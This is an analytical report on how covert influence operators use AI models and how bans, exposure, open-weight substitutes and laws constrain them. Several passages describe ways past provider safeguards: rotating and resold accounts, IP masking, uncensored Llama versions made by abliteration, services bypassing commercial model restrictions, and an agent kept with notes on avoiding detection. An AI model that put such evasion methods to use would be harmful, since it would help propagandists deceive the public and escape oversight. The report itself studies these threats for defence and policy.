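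The Bangladeshi activist planned for bans by rotating through 29 Claude accounts. The activist's program prompted Claude for 15 headlines, three invented stories and 15 image prompts per run. Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories, which implies about 100 runs, or three or four per account. Losing one account would therefore have disrupted the operation very little. A second program scheduled YouTube videos at least a month ahead, so closing all 29 accounts would not have stopped those already queued. Anthropic could only pass what it knew to the platforms.

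### Hidden, rotated and resold accounts

Operators who want to get back in usually hide where they are, open new accounts, or buy access from someone else. Buying access is becoming an organised trade. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in May 2026 that hostile groups were using intermediary services that pool accounts from several providers, along with software that registers new accounts automatically. Some exploited free trials, which also lowered the cost. The groups Google names are hackers, and it does not report any influence operation buying access this way. But Anthropic found that some influence operators reached Claude through third-party services that masked their IP addresses, and resellers have little reason to treat influence operators differently from hackers.

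Services that pool accounts make a ban less useful because an account no longer corresponds to one person. Each customer's requests are scattered among several accounts and mixed with those of unrelated customers, so the patterns of behaviour that investigators rely on are much fainter, and closing one account just sends the traffic through the others. The provider also loses clues such as payment details and regular working hours. Google suggests looking for the pooling services' own network traffic, which would let a provider act against the intermediary without identifying each customer.

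Identity checks and approval for resellers make each replacement account more expensive. They also burden honest users, including dissidents who have good reasons not to show a passport to an American company.

Some operators don't need a replacement because they already use several models. The user behind Dr Manuel Godsin, the invented academic, asked ChatGPT to write image prompts for Google's Gemini and to modify a picture that Gemini seemed to have made. The Chinese police unit apparently ran models on its own machines. If OpenAI is right that the A2Z ban worked because the operators depended on one company, a ban is less likely to stop operators like these for as long.

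### How long operations stay down

Providers rarely publish the dates needed to measure an interruption. Three cases allow at least a rough estimate.

| Operation | What the provider did | Next known activity | Interruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign against Takaichi | Refused to help, mid-October 2025 | Posts by 27 October 2025 | Two weeks at most |
| A2Z | Closed access, early June 2024 | Some accounts active again in late August 2024 | About 12 weeks |
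| Stop News | Published a report, October 2024 | Newsreader videos in January 2025 | About three months at most |

Only the A2Z figure measures an observed pause. The other two figures are upper limits, and either operation may not have paused at all. Twelve weeks can be a long time before an election, so the timing of a ban may matter as much as its severity. A provider that closes the accounts early gains that time but loses the chance to learn more about the network.

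Researchers have studied removals from social media more thoroughly because they can observe users before and after. *You Can't Stay Here* (Chandrasekharan et al., 2017) examined Reddit's 2015 ban on two hateful forums. More of the forums' users than expected left the site, and those who stayed cut their use of hate speech by at least 80%. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro et al., 2021) followed two communities that moved to their own websites after Reddit acted against them. Both had fewer posts and active users after moving, but members of one, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, became more hostile.

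These results probably overstate how much a provider's ban can disrupt an influence operation. Forum members come for each other's company, and many drift away when the forum moves, but a contractor goes wherever the client pays. Removal from social media also destroys an audience that took time to build. Meta took down a Facebook page belonging to the Godsin operation that had about 3,000 followers, while three of the operation's other pages, all newly created, had almost none. A banned ChatGPT user loses saved conversations and perhaps a month's subscription, but keeps the audience.

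Even large takedowns don't reliably end a state's operation. In August 2023 Meta attributed a large Chinese network known as Spamouflage to people associated with Chinese law enforcement. The Chinese user's reports to ChatGPT described many of the same targets and tactics. OpenAI noted that the posts against Takaichi, made more than two years after Meta's announcement, used some of the same websites. One X account insulted a well-known Chinese dissident in January 2025, then posted nothing until it attacked Takaichi that November.

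### What exposure adds

A threat report can do damage that a ban cannot, especially to operators who rely on a good reputation. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* describes fake journalists and a fake research centre that were useful only as long as editors and officials believed in them. After OpenAI published its findings, the Middle East Monitor took down the pages of the fake authors it had hosted. The operators can invent new journalists, but each one needs a biography and a publishing record before an editor is likely to trust it. An operator with a thousand anonymous accounts loses much less from publicity because it has no reputation to protect.

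Exposure can also embarrass a company that has ordinary clients. According to Malaysiakini's *Istanbul tech firm rejects claims it abused Claude AI* (2026), BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, the firm that Anthropic linked to the Malaysian platform, denied any "involvement, knowledge, or approval". It opened an internal review that would consider whether people formerly associated with the company had used its name or digital assets without its knowledge, and promised to file a criminal complaint against those responsible. This response suggests that BBS expected the accusation to hurt its business. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute because the strongest evidence is in Anthropic's records.

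Malaysia's communications ministry told parliament that it had asked Anthropic for information, according to *Malasia pide explicaciones a Anthropic por presunta operación para manipular a votantes* (ABC Color, 2026). On 23 November the deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, said the regulator had made no further progress because Anthropic had not replied. A member of parliament complained of hearing the same answer on 11 November, according to *No progress in AI political influence probe as MCMC awaits Anthropic response* (Morden, 2026).

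Anthropic might have good reason to be careful about handing over private records, because they could go to a government with an interest in the case. The operator had sought a contract with the same regulator, and someone had asked the platform for a million artificial views for the sitting prime minister, though nothing in Anthropic's account shows that the prime minister knew about the request. But without more evidence from Anthropic, ten weeks of publicity had produced a denial and a stalled investigation.

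Governments can also impose penalties, with mixed results. In 2023 the US Justice Department charged 34 Chinese police officers over a campaign to harass dissidents abroad. American courts cannot reach them while they stay in China, and similar work has continued. The Russian network Rybar was under sanctions when one of its users had ChatGPT write comments promoting REST Media, a news outlet that researchers have linked to it. Sanctions may still have cost these operators money, restricted their travel or discouraged firms from working with them, but those effects would not appear in ChatGPT logs.

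Operators themselves mention losing time to enforcement. The Chinese operators who campaigned against American data centres wrote a report, quoted by CyberScoop, that listed "maintaining long term account viability by anticipating platform enforcement" among their goals. Staff who plan around enforcement have less time for propaganda, though how much less is unknown. These particular precautions were against social media companies, and no comparable document has shown operators worrying as much about losing access to a chatbot.

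### What would count as proof of deterrence

Criminologists distinguish between discouraging someone who has already been punished and discouraging others who hear about the punishment. A2Z, Stop News and the Kenyan marketer all came back, which is evidence against the first kind. But they are a biased sample, because an operator who gives up after a ban never appears in a second report. The reports also leave out any operator who reads about a ban and decides against using AI.

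You cannot tell from case counts whether exposure deters firms or leads them to hide better. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that 40 firms misuse a provider's model in one year, and the provider catches and reports ten. If it catches and reports five the next year, fear of exposure may have put off 20 firms, with the provider still catching a quarter of the rest. Or all 40 may have tried again and hidden better, so that the provider caught only an eighth.

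Measuring whether banned operators return would be fairly easy. Providers could do for every operation what OpenAI did for A2Z, checking the associated websites and social media accounts at fixed intervals after the ban, and publish how many had resumed and how soon. To test whether publicity adds to the effect of a ban, a provider could publish a randomly chosen half of its cases immediately and the other half six months later. If the operators in the first half were slower to return, publicity would be the likely reason. Comparing the cases that providers now publish with those they don't would be less reliable, because providers tend to publish the most striking ones.

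Showing that bans deter some people from ever trying requires evidence from outside the provider. The most direct evidence would be a leaked message in which a contractor turned down a job, or told a client to avoid AI, for fear of a ban. Leaks from Politology and the operators' own status reports show that such documents exist on other subjects. Prices would be another clue, since influence is now sold commercially and a firm that expects to lose accounts and customers should charge more. A provider could also introduce identity checks in some countries before others and see whether attempts fell only where the checks applied. It would need its competitors' figures as well, because it could not otherwise distinguish operators who had moved to another company's model from those who had given up.

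## Can operators switch to open-weight models?

Yes, and several already run models of their own. An operator who moves to another provider may be caught there too, as the Kenyan marketer was by Anthropic. If the operator instead downloads an open-weight model and runs it privately, no provider can read the requests. Operators lose very little by doing this when they write posts and articles. Closed models seem to have a larger advantage in building software, holding long conversations and running agents (models that carry out a series of steps with little supervision), and operators keep returning to them despite the risk of getting caught.

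### The limit on what a ban can take away

A banned operator loses one model but can still use the next best one. The most a provider can deny an operator is therefore:

*D* = (*P* − *S*) + *K*

- *D* is the operator's greatest possible loss from the ban.
- *P* is what the provider's model would have been worth to the operator while the ban lasts, minus the cost of using it.
- *S* is what the best substitute is worth over the same period, also minus its cost. The substitute may be a competitor's model, an open-weight model or a team of hired writers, whichever serves the operator best.
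- *K* is the one-off cost of switching, such as buying hardware, rebuilding software, rewriting prompts and losing time.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a closed model is worth $10,000 a month to an operator, an open-weight model is worth $9,000 a month, and switching costs $2,000. A six-month ban from the closed model would then cost the operator at most $8,000 ($6,000 in lost value plus the switching cost), even though the closed model would have been worth $60,000.

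A provider has little control over *S*. If it bans an operator but its competitors do not, the operator can switch to a competitor's model, and *P* − *S* is close to zero. If every provider of closed models banned the same operator, *S* would fall, but only to the value of the best open-weight model the operator could run. Nobody can recall model weights that people have already downloaded, so this minimum can rise but not fall.

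The formula measures only the loss of the model and leaves out damage to the operator's reputation. The risk of exposure does lower *P*, since an investigator might read the plans for a covert campaign if the operator makes them on a provider's servers. A cautious operator might therefore choose a private model before any provider has banned them.

### Operators who run their own models

CopyCop, a Russian network of fake news sites also known as Storm-1516, is the best-documented case. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) attributes the sites to John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, with support from Russian military intelligence (the GRU) and the Moscow-based Center for Geopolitical Expertise. Researchers have linked Dougan to DC Weekly, the site that used GPT-3 in 2023. If that link is right, the same operator moved from a closed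 model to open-weight ones.

By September 2025 the network had set up more than 300 sites that year. Several clues pointed to a privately run model:

- Dougan told a Moscow meeting in January 2025 that he had asked the state news agency TASS for articles with which to retrain Western models, and mentioned an "uncensored" version of Meta's Llama.
- A server tied to him displayed the login page of a program that people use to chat with models on their own machines.
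- In a French television interview, the camera showed a script of his that called Ollama, a program for running models locally. Dougan also said in the interview that he did not rely on commercial services.

Recorded Future named two likely candidates for the model Dougan used, both uncensored versions of the Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights. An article on one of the sites contained stray model output that listed January 2023 as the knowledge cutoff. The company looked for a Llama model with a similar cutoff, then picked the two most popular uncensored versions. The identification is uncertain because cutoff dates in model output are often wrong, and Dougan could have used a less popular version.

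Meta trains Llama to refuse some requests, but volunteers publish uncensored versions with most of that behaviour removed. Some retrain the model on examples that contain no refusals. Others use a method called abliteration. They compare the model's internal activity on requests it refuses and requests it accepts, find the pattern that separates the two, and remove it from the weights.

These methods can also make a model worse at following instructions, which is one drawback of switching. CopyCop's software needed each article in JSON, a structured data format, but the model sometimes produced a message saying that the source text was unclear and asking for more context, and the site published that message instead. The French advertising agency LKM Company also required JSON from Claude and published thousands of articles that way. CopyCop's mistakes were embarrassing and helped researchers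 trace its methods, but the operators evidently did not think them serious enough to stop.

Dougan said he wanted other models because Western ones were biased, and he wanted models trained "from the Russian perspective". No public evidence shows that a ban pushed him to switch. The open-weight model was better for him in at least one respect, because retraining it gave him control over its point of view, which a closed provider would have been unlikely to allow.

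CopyCop still reached people with a weaker model. According to Recorded Future, its stories routinely reached Categories 3 and 4 on the Breakout Scale, and one had earlier reached Category 5. Most operations that OpenAI and Anthropic caught using much better models scored lower. CopyCop's reach came from faked videos, invented whistleblowers and a circle of pro-Russian influencers who spread the stories. As at DC Weekly, the AI-written articles were mostly filler. Of 35 new sites aimed at Americans, only six had carried stories the network made up or been mentioned on social media. The rest published rewritten news.

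The US Treasury Department had described part of this arrangement nine months earlier, in December 2024. Its notice, *Treasury Sanctions Entities in Iran and Russia*, accused the Center for Geopolitical Expertise of using generative AI to write false stories about the American election. The center had built its own server for the AI tools to avoid foreign web-hosting companies that would have blocked it. The GRU paid to build and maintain the server, supported at least 100 websites, and helped pay the rent for the apartment where the server was kept. The Treasury did not name the model or publish its evidence.

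Here *K* was the cost of a server and part of the rent on an apartment, a small sum for a military intelligence service. The server also gave the centre a way around controls imposed by another kind of supplier, web hosts. The Treasury did not report that an AI provider had refused to serve the centre beforehand.

Chinese firms have less need to switch because they can start with a domestic open-weight model. GoLaxy, a Beijing company founded by the Chinese Academy of Sciences, became known through a leak of 399 pages of internal documents, described in The Record's *The GoLaxy papers*. The documents contained files on 2,000 American public figures and at least 117 Republican members of Congress. GoLaxy called its product the Smart Propaganda System, or GoPro, according to a copy of a *New York Times* report in the AI Incident Database. According to *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (Benson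 and Goldstein, 2026), the company collects social media data, builds a profile of each target, and uses AI personas that adapt to that person. (This is Brett Goldstein of Vanderbilt University, not the Goldstein who led the 2023 report on automated propaganda.) Axios reported that the personas ran on DeepSeek's open-weight reasoning model.

How much of this works is in dispute. Some passages in the documents suggested that the personas were already active in Hong Kong and Taiwan. GoLaxy denied the allegations, and parts of its website disappeared after the *Times* asked for comment. Ohlberg's *Outsourcing Influence* (2026) reports that researchers who examined the accounts named in the files found them at an early stage, with no sign yet of sophisticated campaigns. It concludes that fully autonomous systems are mostly still in testing and that most products depend on human operators. Internal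 documents from a propaganda vendor should also be read with the same suspicion as any operator's progress report.

Ohlberg describes an industry in which many competing firms sell thousands of Chinese government offices tools for monitoring and steering online opinion. Even officials in small, remote cities now want to monitor Western platforms and control thousands of fake accounts on them. Firms now ease a shortage of foreign-language staff by building DeepSeek's R1 into their products or basing their own models on it. If an American provider banned all of these firms, those already using R1 would lose little.

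Chinese police may have made the same choice. In one monthly report, the ChatGPT user linked to law enforcement claimed that teams in the user's province had experimented with the language models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, and with YOLOv8, which recognises objects in images. Other reports described using AI for monitoring, profiling, translation and writing. OpenAI could not confirm the trials. The claim is plausible because the user had no obvious reason to invent it, but "experimented" may mean only that someone installed the models and tried them.

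Operation Overload, the pro-Russian campaign that faked a journalist's voice, shows that images also became easier to produce. According to Reader Supported News' *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools*, a copy of a *WIRED* article, the campaign made 587 pieces of content in eight months, most of them with AI. A summary on the website DEV Community, also titled *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools*, gives a total of 230 for the previous year and names the image generator Flux AI. Flux's developer has published the weights of some versions, so the operators could have run one of those themselves. But the researchers described the tools as free online consumer products, which suggests that the operators used websites. A free service that does little to police its users can also substitute for a stricter provider, and it requires no special hardware.

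### What 50,000 posts cost

The Chinese user's tally of 50,000 posts on Western platforms can serve as an example. Providers charge by the token, a fragment of text averaging about three-quarters of an English word. If each post is 60 tokens long (about 45 words) and the operator sends a separate request for each one, with 500 tokens of instructions, the job needs 25 million tokens of input and 3 million of output. The prices below are round assumptions, and doubling any of them would not change the conclusion.

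| Method | Assumptions | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Paid closed model | $5 per million tokens of input, $25 per million of output | $200 |
| Small open-weight model on one rented graphics processor | 50 tokens a second for about 17 hours, at $3 an hour | $50 |
| Large open-weight model on a rented machine with eight processors | Ten hours at $25 an hour | $250 |
| Human writers | Five minutes a post, paid $1,000 for a 160-hour month | $26,000 |

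Many newer models write hidden reasoning before they answer, and providers charge for that reasoning. Ten tokens of reasoning for every token of post would raise the cost of using the closed model to about $950, still a small fraction of the cost of human writers. Asking for 50 posts at a time, as the Kenyan marketer did, would reduce that $950.

Closed and open-weight models each save the operator about $25,000 in writing costs. A ban that pushes the operator to an open-weight model reduces that saving by at most $150. Setting up the rented machine might take a competent programmer a day or two.

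The same user claimed that 300 operators worked in one province. At $1,000 a month each, they would cost $300,000 a month. Writing all 50,000 posts by hand would take them less than a tenth of a month's working hours. The reports do not establish that the 300 people and the 50,000 posts belonged to the same unit or period, so this comparison gives only a sense of scale. It suggests that a large organisation spends most of its effort on work other than writing, such as keeping accounts alive, choosing targets and reporting to superiors. A single activist would need more than two years of full-time work to write 50,000 posts. An open-weight model can save that person as much of that time as a closed one, if they have the skill to run it or can find a host that does not ask how it is used.

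The example leaves out the tasks where model quality matters most. Writing a post takes one short request, and a bad post is easy to discard. Planning a campaign, building software to run a thousand accounts, and maintaining long conversations all require a model to handle many linked steps without losing track.

These tasks also use far more computing. Suppose 1,000 personas each reply to 20 messages a day, and the model rereads 10,000 tokens of history and instructions for each reply. That comes to 200 million input tokens a day, which would cost about $1,000 at the closed-model price above, compared with $600 a day for the eight-processor machine. Providers often discount text that a model has recently read, which could reverse the comparison. At this scale, price could be a reason to choose either kind of model, but an operator would also have to consider which makes fewer mistakes.

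### Why operators still use closed models

In June 2026, OpenAI called it "ironic" that two Chinese operations had used American AI to criticise American AI when Chinese models were available. It said it could not determine why they had done so. The operators had to use VPNs to reach ChatGPT and risked being caught, as they eventually were.

Some of their requests suggest that convenience was a large part of why they used ChatGPT. One group had it extract usernames from text, remove links and arrange data for spreadsheets, which a small model or a short script could do. The group also asked for comments, comic strips, edited pictures and code to log in to several social media platforms. The other group wanted comments in English, Italian, Japanese and the traditional Chinese script used in Taiwan. One subscription covered all of this, with no machine to maintain and no separate image generator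 to install. The police user's case fits the same explanation, since he or she used ChatGPT to polish monthly reports even though colleagues reportedly had local models.

Better writing in foreign languages may be another reason. CopyCop used local open-weight models to publish in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili, but nobody has compared its Swahili with ChatGPT's.

Closed models probably appeal to operators most for software work. The Turkish firm behind the Malaysian platform used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to build the dashboards that ran its fake accounts. According to Anthropic, the Iranian exile group shared an agent called "Viktor" among its staff. Each workspace kept files of banned words, approved sources and ways to avoid detection, so the agent could keep producing material without a person directing each session.

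Small differences in reliability compound quickly in this kind of work. If a task has 50 steps and any mistake spoils the result, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time succeeds in about 61% of attempts (0.99⁵⁰), while one that is right 95% of the time succeeds in about 8% (0.95⁵⁰). The second model is nearly useless for the task, although a reader comparing single answers might hardly notice the difference. Real agents can correct some of their mistakes, which reduces the effect.

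In a fraud case from the same Anthropic report, the operators divided work among several models. A network of fake dating apps used Claude for its automated personas, which sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. A smaller model from another developer suggested short replies for human staff to tap, and a third model made pictures. The network paid for a stronger model to sustain long conversations and used a cheaper one for short replies. Propagandists with the same skills could do likewise, and a ban from the stronger model would then hurt only their long conversations.

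Criminals who advertise independence from the big providers often still depend on them. Google Threat Intelligence Group's February 2026 report describes Xanthorox, an underground service that claimed to run its own model but relied on commercial models whose restrictions its operators had bypassed. They evidently found this easier than running their own model.

This evidence doesn't show how many operators prefer closed models. OpenAI and Anthropic can see only people who use their products, so every operator they report has chosen a closed model. An operator running a private model is discovered only through a leak, a careless interview or a stray message in a published article. Local use is therefore probably undercounted more than ChatGPT or Claude use.

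### The gap between open and closed models

In late 2026 the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, are some months behind the strongest closed ones. A provider's refusal to help with a particular task therefore mainly delays an operator until an open-weight model can do it well enough. Open-weight models can already write articles and posts well enough, and developers can also train small ones to be persuasive in conversation. Providers may keep their advantage longer for dependable agents, because closed models keep improving too.

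The operators in threat reports were not always using the best closed models. Anthropic found its September 2026 influence cases on its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not on its stronger Fable or Mythos models, partly because Fable had been on general sale only since June. Still, an open-weight model would not have needed to match Anthropic's best models to replace the ones these operators used.

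Few operators run the best open-weight models. CopyCop, for example, was probably using Llama 3 in 2025, a model released in April 2024. Hardware is one reason. A model with 8 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 16 gigabytes and fits on a single good graphics card. The full DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion weights and takes up 671 gigabytes even at one byte each, so it needs a machine with many expensive processors. DeepSeek also released much smaller models under the R1 name, and the police user's report does not make clear which size the teams had tried. A ministry or a firm like GoLaxy can afford the full version. An activist in rural Bangladesh would have to rent a machine or use a smaller model.

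### Copying closed models by distillation

One way to narrow the gap is distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's answers. The developer sends many questions to a stronger "teacher" model, saves its replies, and adjusts the weights of a "student" model to make those replies more probable in response to the same questions. The replies are most useful when they include the teacher's reasoning, because the student can then learn the steps as well as the conclusion. Developers often distil their own models, as DeepSeek did to make its smaller versions of R1, but providers object when a competitor distils their models without permission.

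Anthropic accused seven Chinese companies of doing this to Claude in 2026, and published counts for five of them.

| Company and its models | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (Qwen) | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI (Kimi) | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (GLM) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
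| Xiaomi (MiMo) | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

The periods differ, so the totals are not directly comparable. DeepSeek averaged about 860,000 exchanges a day, roughly half of Alibaba's average. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges in a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic banned one group of accounts, the traffic quickly moved to another. Google Threat Intelligence Group described a smaller attempt on Gemini, which used over 100,000 prompts apparently intended to reproduce its reasoning in languages other than English. Google says it detected the attempt as it happened.

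Distillation matters for influence operations because several of these companies publish the weights of many of their models. Capabilities that a Chinese laboratory copies from Claude can therefore reach any propagandist who downloads the new model, including one Anthropic has banned. The copying concentrated on reasoning, programming and tool use, where closed models are hardest to replace. Anthropic says its safeguards do not carry over, so any refusals in the new model have to come from that model's developer.

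It is unclear how much distillation has narrowed the gap. Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant gains from fewer exchanges than these companies collected. But the companies also do their own research, and nobody outside them can separate the two contributions. Anthropic has a commercial interest in presenting its competitors' progress as stolen, and only it holds the full records of the traffic. The companies did go to considerable trouble to obtain Claude's answers, which is evidence that a gap remained.

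Anthropic also found that some of these companies sent their own customers' requests to Claude. Over one ten-day period, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests and showed customers Claude's replies as if Kimi had written them. DeepSeek did the same with selected requests from people using certain programming tools. The forwarded requests included some from engineers building a case management system for a Chinese police bureau and from someone handling data from a Russian defence agency. None of Anthropic's examples is an influence operation, but a propagandist who pays a Chinese company for access to avoid an American provider may still end up in that provider's records. Operators can rule this out only by running a model on their own machine or on one they rent and control.

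### Making open-weight models harder to misuse

Some proposals aim to make an open-weight model less useful to operators, lowering *S*, or harder to adapt, raising *K*. These proposals are better suited to dangerous technical knowledge than to propaganda.

Developers could remove harmful material from a model's training data. This could work for specialised instructions, such as how to make a nerve agent, because they appear in relatively few documents. But it could not remove the ability to write a persuasive article in the voice of a worried mother, which a model learns from novels, newspapers and millions of ordinary posts. A model trained without such writing would be of little use.

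Researchers are also trying to train refusals that survive retraining, but volunteers can currently remove refusals cheaply, as they did to make the uncensored Llama models. Even permanent refusals would do little against requests that look harmless, such as rewriting a news story, because a model running on the operator's machine cannot check whether the person asking controls 300 fake news sites.

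Watermarking makes a model favour certain words in a pattern that software can detect afterwards. If the developer adds the watermark through the program that runs the model, an operator can switch it off. Building it into the weights makes it harder to remove, but retraining the model or having another model paraphrase the text can weaken it. A social media company could also learn from a watermark only that a machine wrote the text, which is now true of a lot of honest writing.

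Developers could instead hold back their most capable models, or release them in stages as OpenAI did with GPT-2. This would preserve the provider's advantage in agents and software for a while. But it would need the cooperation of Chinese developers, whose models are now the best substitutes, and it would not affect models already released. It would also take useful tools from researchers, small companies and people who do not want an American or Chinese firm to read their work.

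Websites that distribute models could refuse to carry uncensored versions, and companies that rent out processors could cut off known propagandists. Neither measure would stop a determined state, but both would make switching harder for small operators, who have the least money and technical help. Few of them could get a military intelligence service to pay for a server, as the Moscow centre did.

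## Do any treaties or laws restrain AI propaganda?

Treaties and laws restrain AI propaganda only slightly. No treaty generally bans covert influence operations, with or without AI. European law requires providers to mark what their models generate and to assess how far the most powerful models could manipulate people. Sanctions make it illegal to serve some named operators. These rules mostly apply to companies in countries that already object to the propaganda, and rarely affect the governments that commission it.

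### The broadcasting treaty of 1936

States once wrote a treaty about a new propaganda technology, radio. In September 1936, at a League of Nations conference in Geneva, representatives of 28 states concluded the *International Convention concerning the Use of Broadcasting in the Cause of Peace* (1937). They promised to stop transmissions from their territory that would incite people to disturb another member's internal order or security, and to keep their stations from inciting war. They also had to stop broadcasts likely to harm international understanding through statements that the broadcaster knew or should have known were incorrect, and to correct errors discovered later as soon as possible.

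Article 6 extended these duties to private companies by requiring governments to write suitable conditions into broadcasters' charters, concessions or regulations, and to enforce them. A broadcaster controlled its transmitter much as a provider controls its servers, so the result resembled a usage policy that the state had ordered the company to adopt. The rules themselves differed, because the convention dealt with incitement and falsehood but did not forbid a station to hide who was behind it. Britain, which ratified in 1937, later ran wartime stations that pretended to be German, including one whose announcer posed as a disgruntled Prussian officer.

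The governments that most worried their neighbours stayed out of the convention. The Poverty Bay Herald's *Influence of Radio* (1936) reported that Italy took a prominent part in the discussions but withdrew its delegation just before the signing, and that Hungary also did not sign. Germany, Japan and the United States did not join either. The convention took effect in April 1938, 17 months before the Second World War began in Europe. Grandin (1939), in *The Political Use of the Radio*, concluded that broadcasting "serves often to incite hatred throughout the world".

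Late in the Cold War, several Western states left the convention as Eastern bloc states joined it. The Soviet Union had signed in 1936 but ratified only in 1983, according to the United Nations' official membership record, *International Convention Concerning the Use of Broadcasting in the Cause of Peace*. Hungary, Czechoslovakia, East Germany and Mongolia followed within about two years. Between 1982 and 1985, the Netherlands, France, Australia and Britain gave notice that they were leaving. France said its 1982 broadcasting law seemed incompatible with the convention. Eastern governments had long objected to Western radio stations aimed at their citizens, and the convention gave them a legal argument against those stations, which may have influenced some of the departures. The Dutch, however, gave notice 18 days before the Soviet ratification reached the UN.

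Russia is still a member, along with Norway, Sweden, India, Brazil and others. On paper it must therefore stop stations on its territory from broadcasting harmful statements they know to be false. Three things make this nearly useless against a modern influence operation:

- The text covers broadcasting, so its application to a post on X is doubtful at best.
- It covers only transmissions from a member's own territory. The Wagner-founded radio station in the Central African Republic broadcasts from Bangui, outside Russia.
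- The Soviet Union refused to accept compulsory arbitration or judicial settlement of disputes. It also reserved the right to take any measures against actions that "encroach on the interests of the USSR".

### War propaganda, intervention and voluntary norms

Article 20 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty in force since 1976, requires member countries to prohibit by law any propaganda for war, and any advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that incites discrimination, hostility or violence. The United States ratified the covenant in 1992 on condition that Article 20 would not require it to restrict speech that its constitution protects. Several other democracies also entered reservations to Article 20. China signed the covenant in 1998 but has never ratified it.

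Few of the operations in the threat reports would clearly breach Article 20 even without these reservations. Articles by invented journalists about the war between the United States and Iran are not necessarily propaganda for war, and complaints about electricity prices are not advocacy of hatred. Article 20 concerns what a message urges, whereas providers' rules mainly concern deception about who is sending it.

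The customary rule against intervention in another state's affairs binds every state, whether or not it has signed a treaty. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice described unlawful intervention as coercive interference in matters that a state may decide freely, such as its political system or foreign policy.

Propaganda about an election or a foreign alliance easily meets the first condition. Coercion is harder to establish, because a voter who reads a fake post can still vote as they like. A campaign that gave people the wrong polling date would come closer to coercion, because it could stop them from voting. Some lawyers argue that large-scale deception can also be coercive, since it deprives people of an informed choice, but states have not generally accepted this.

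New Zealand has gone further than most states in describing what might breach the rule against intervening in other states' affairs. The examples in its December 2020 statement of its legal position include a prolonged and coordinated disinformation operation that significantly undermines another state's public health efforts in a pandemic. At the time, the Pentagon was using hundreds of fake accounts to discredit Chinese vaccines in the Philippines. Whether that campaign would meet New Zealand's test depends on how much it undermined Philippine public health efforts, which nobody has measured.

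Most states have also endorsed eleven voluntary norms for conduct online, which a UN group of government experts drew up in 2015. The General Assembly called on states to follow them. The norms cover matters such as attacks on critical infrastructure and the reporting of software flaws, but none prohibits covert propaganda.

In 2021, a later group of experts from 25 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, noted a worrying increase in states' covert online campaigns to influence the processes and stability of other states. The group agreed that such campaigns could threaten international peace but did not add a norm against them.

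### Why states have not agreed on more

Russia and China have repeatedly proposed international rules on this subject under the name "information security". They use the term to cover what information says as well as the protection of computers, networks and data from attack, which Western governments usually call "cybersecurity". In 2011 the two countries, with Tajikistan and Uzbekistan, proposed a code of conduct to the UN. States supporting it would have cooperated in curbing information that incites terrorism, secession or extremism, or that undermines other countries' political, economic and social stability or their "spiritual and cultural environment".

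That wording would cover a network of fake accounts run from St Petersburg, but also an accurate BBC report on corruption in Moscow, an exile newspaper or a Tibetan activist's website. Democracies opposed it because they feared it would give governments an international justification for censorship. They faced the same problem in negotiating the UN convention on cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in 2024. Russia's earlier draft had included offences related to extremism, which the final text left out.

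A ban on concealment, which is closer to what OpenAI and Anthropic forbid, would avoid some of these objections, but democracies protect people who hide their names. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the US Supreme Court upheld a woman's right to distribute anonymous leaflets about a school tax. A dissident writing under a pseudonym needs the same protection. A treaty would have to distinguish real people writing anonymously from fake citizens invented by a government ministry, and governments would have to trust one another to apply the distinction honestly.

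American courts have been wary of even narrow domestic laws. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law against materially deceptive election content, including AI-made fakes, because it violated freedom of speech. The US government would therefore find it hard to promise other countries a domestic ban on such material, though it could still promise to stop its own agencies from producing it.

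Proving who broke a rule would also be difficult. Under the International Law Commission's widely accepted articles on state responsibility (2001), a private group's conduct counts as a state's own if the group acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, so evidence that a contractor's posts help a government is not enough. Anthropic found who ran the French agency's fake news sites but not who paid for them, so its evidence could not have established any state's responsibility. Under the 2015 UN norms, a state that accuses another of wrongful acts should also substantiate the accusation, which is hard to do without exposing intelligence sources or a company's private records.

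### What AI laws require

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, produced the first binding treaty on AI. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence opened for signature in September 2024, and the first signatories included the EU, Britain and the United States. Parties to the treaty must take measures to protect democratic processes, including people's fair access to public debate and their ability to form opinions freely. They must also set transparency rules, including rules for identifying AI-generated content.

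These duties leave each government wide discretion, and the convention does not ban covert propaganda or prescribe any penalty. It also exempts the users most likely to run state influence operations. Members need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, although those activities must still respect international law and democratic institutions. National defence falls outside the convention, so a military propaganda unit could use AI without breaching it. Russia, which the Council of Europe expelled in 2022, and China took no part in the negotiations.

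Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned some AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the techniques have the aim or effect of distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The techniques must also lead people to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

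The EU AI Act's ban on manipulative AI applies more clearly to a chatbot that manipulates the person talking to it than to a fake news site whose operator used a model to write the articles. Even with the chatbot, a regulator would have to link the conversation to a harmful decision. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

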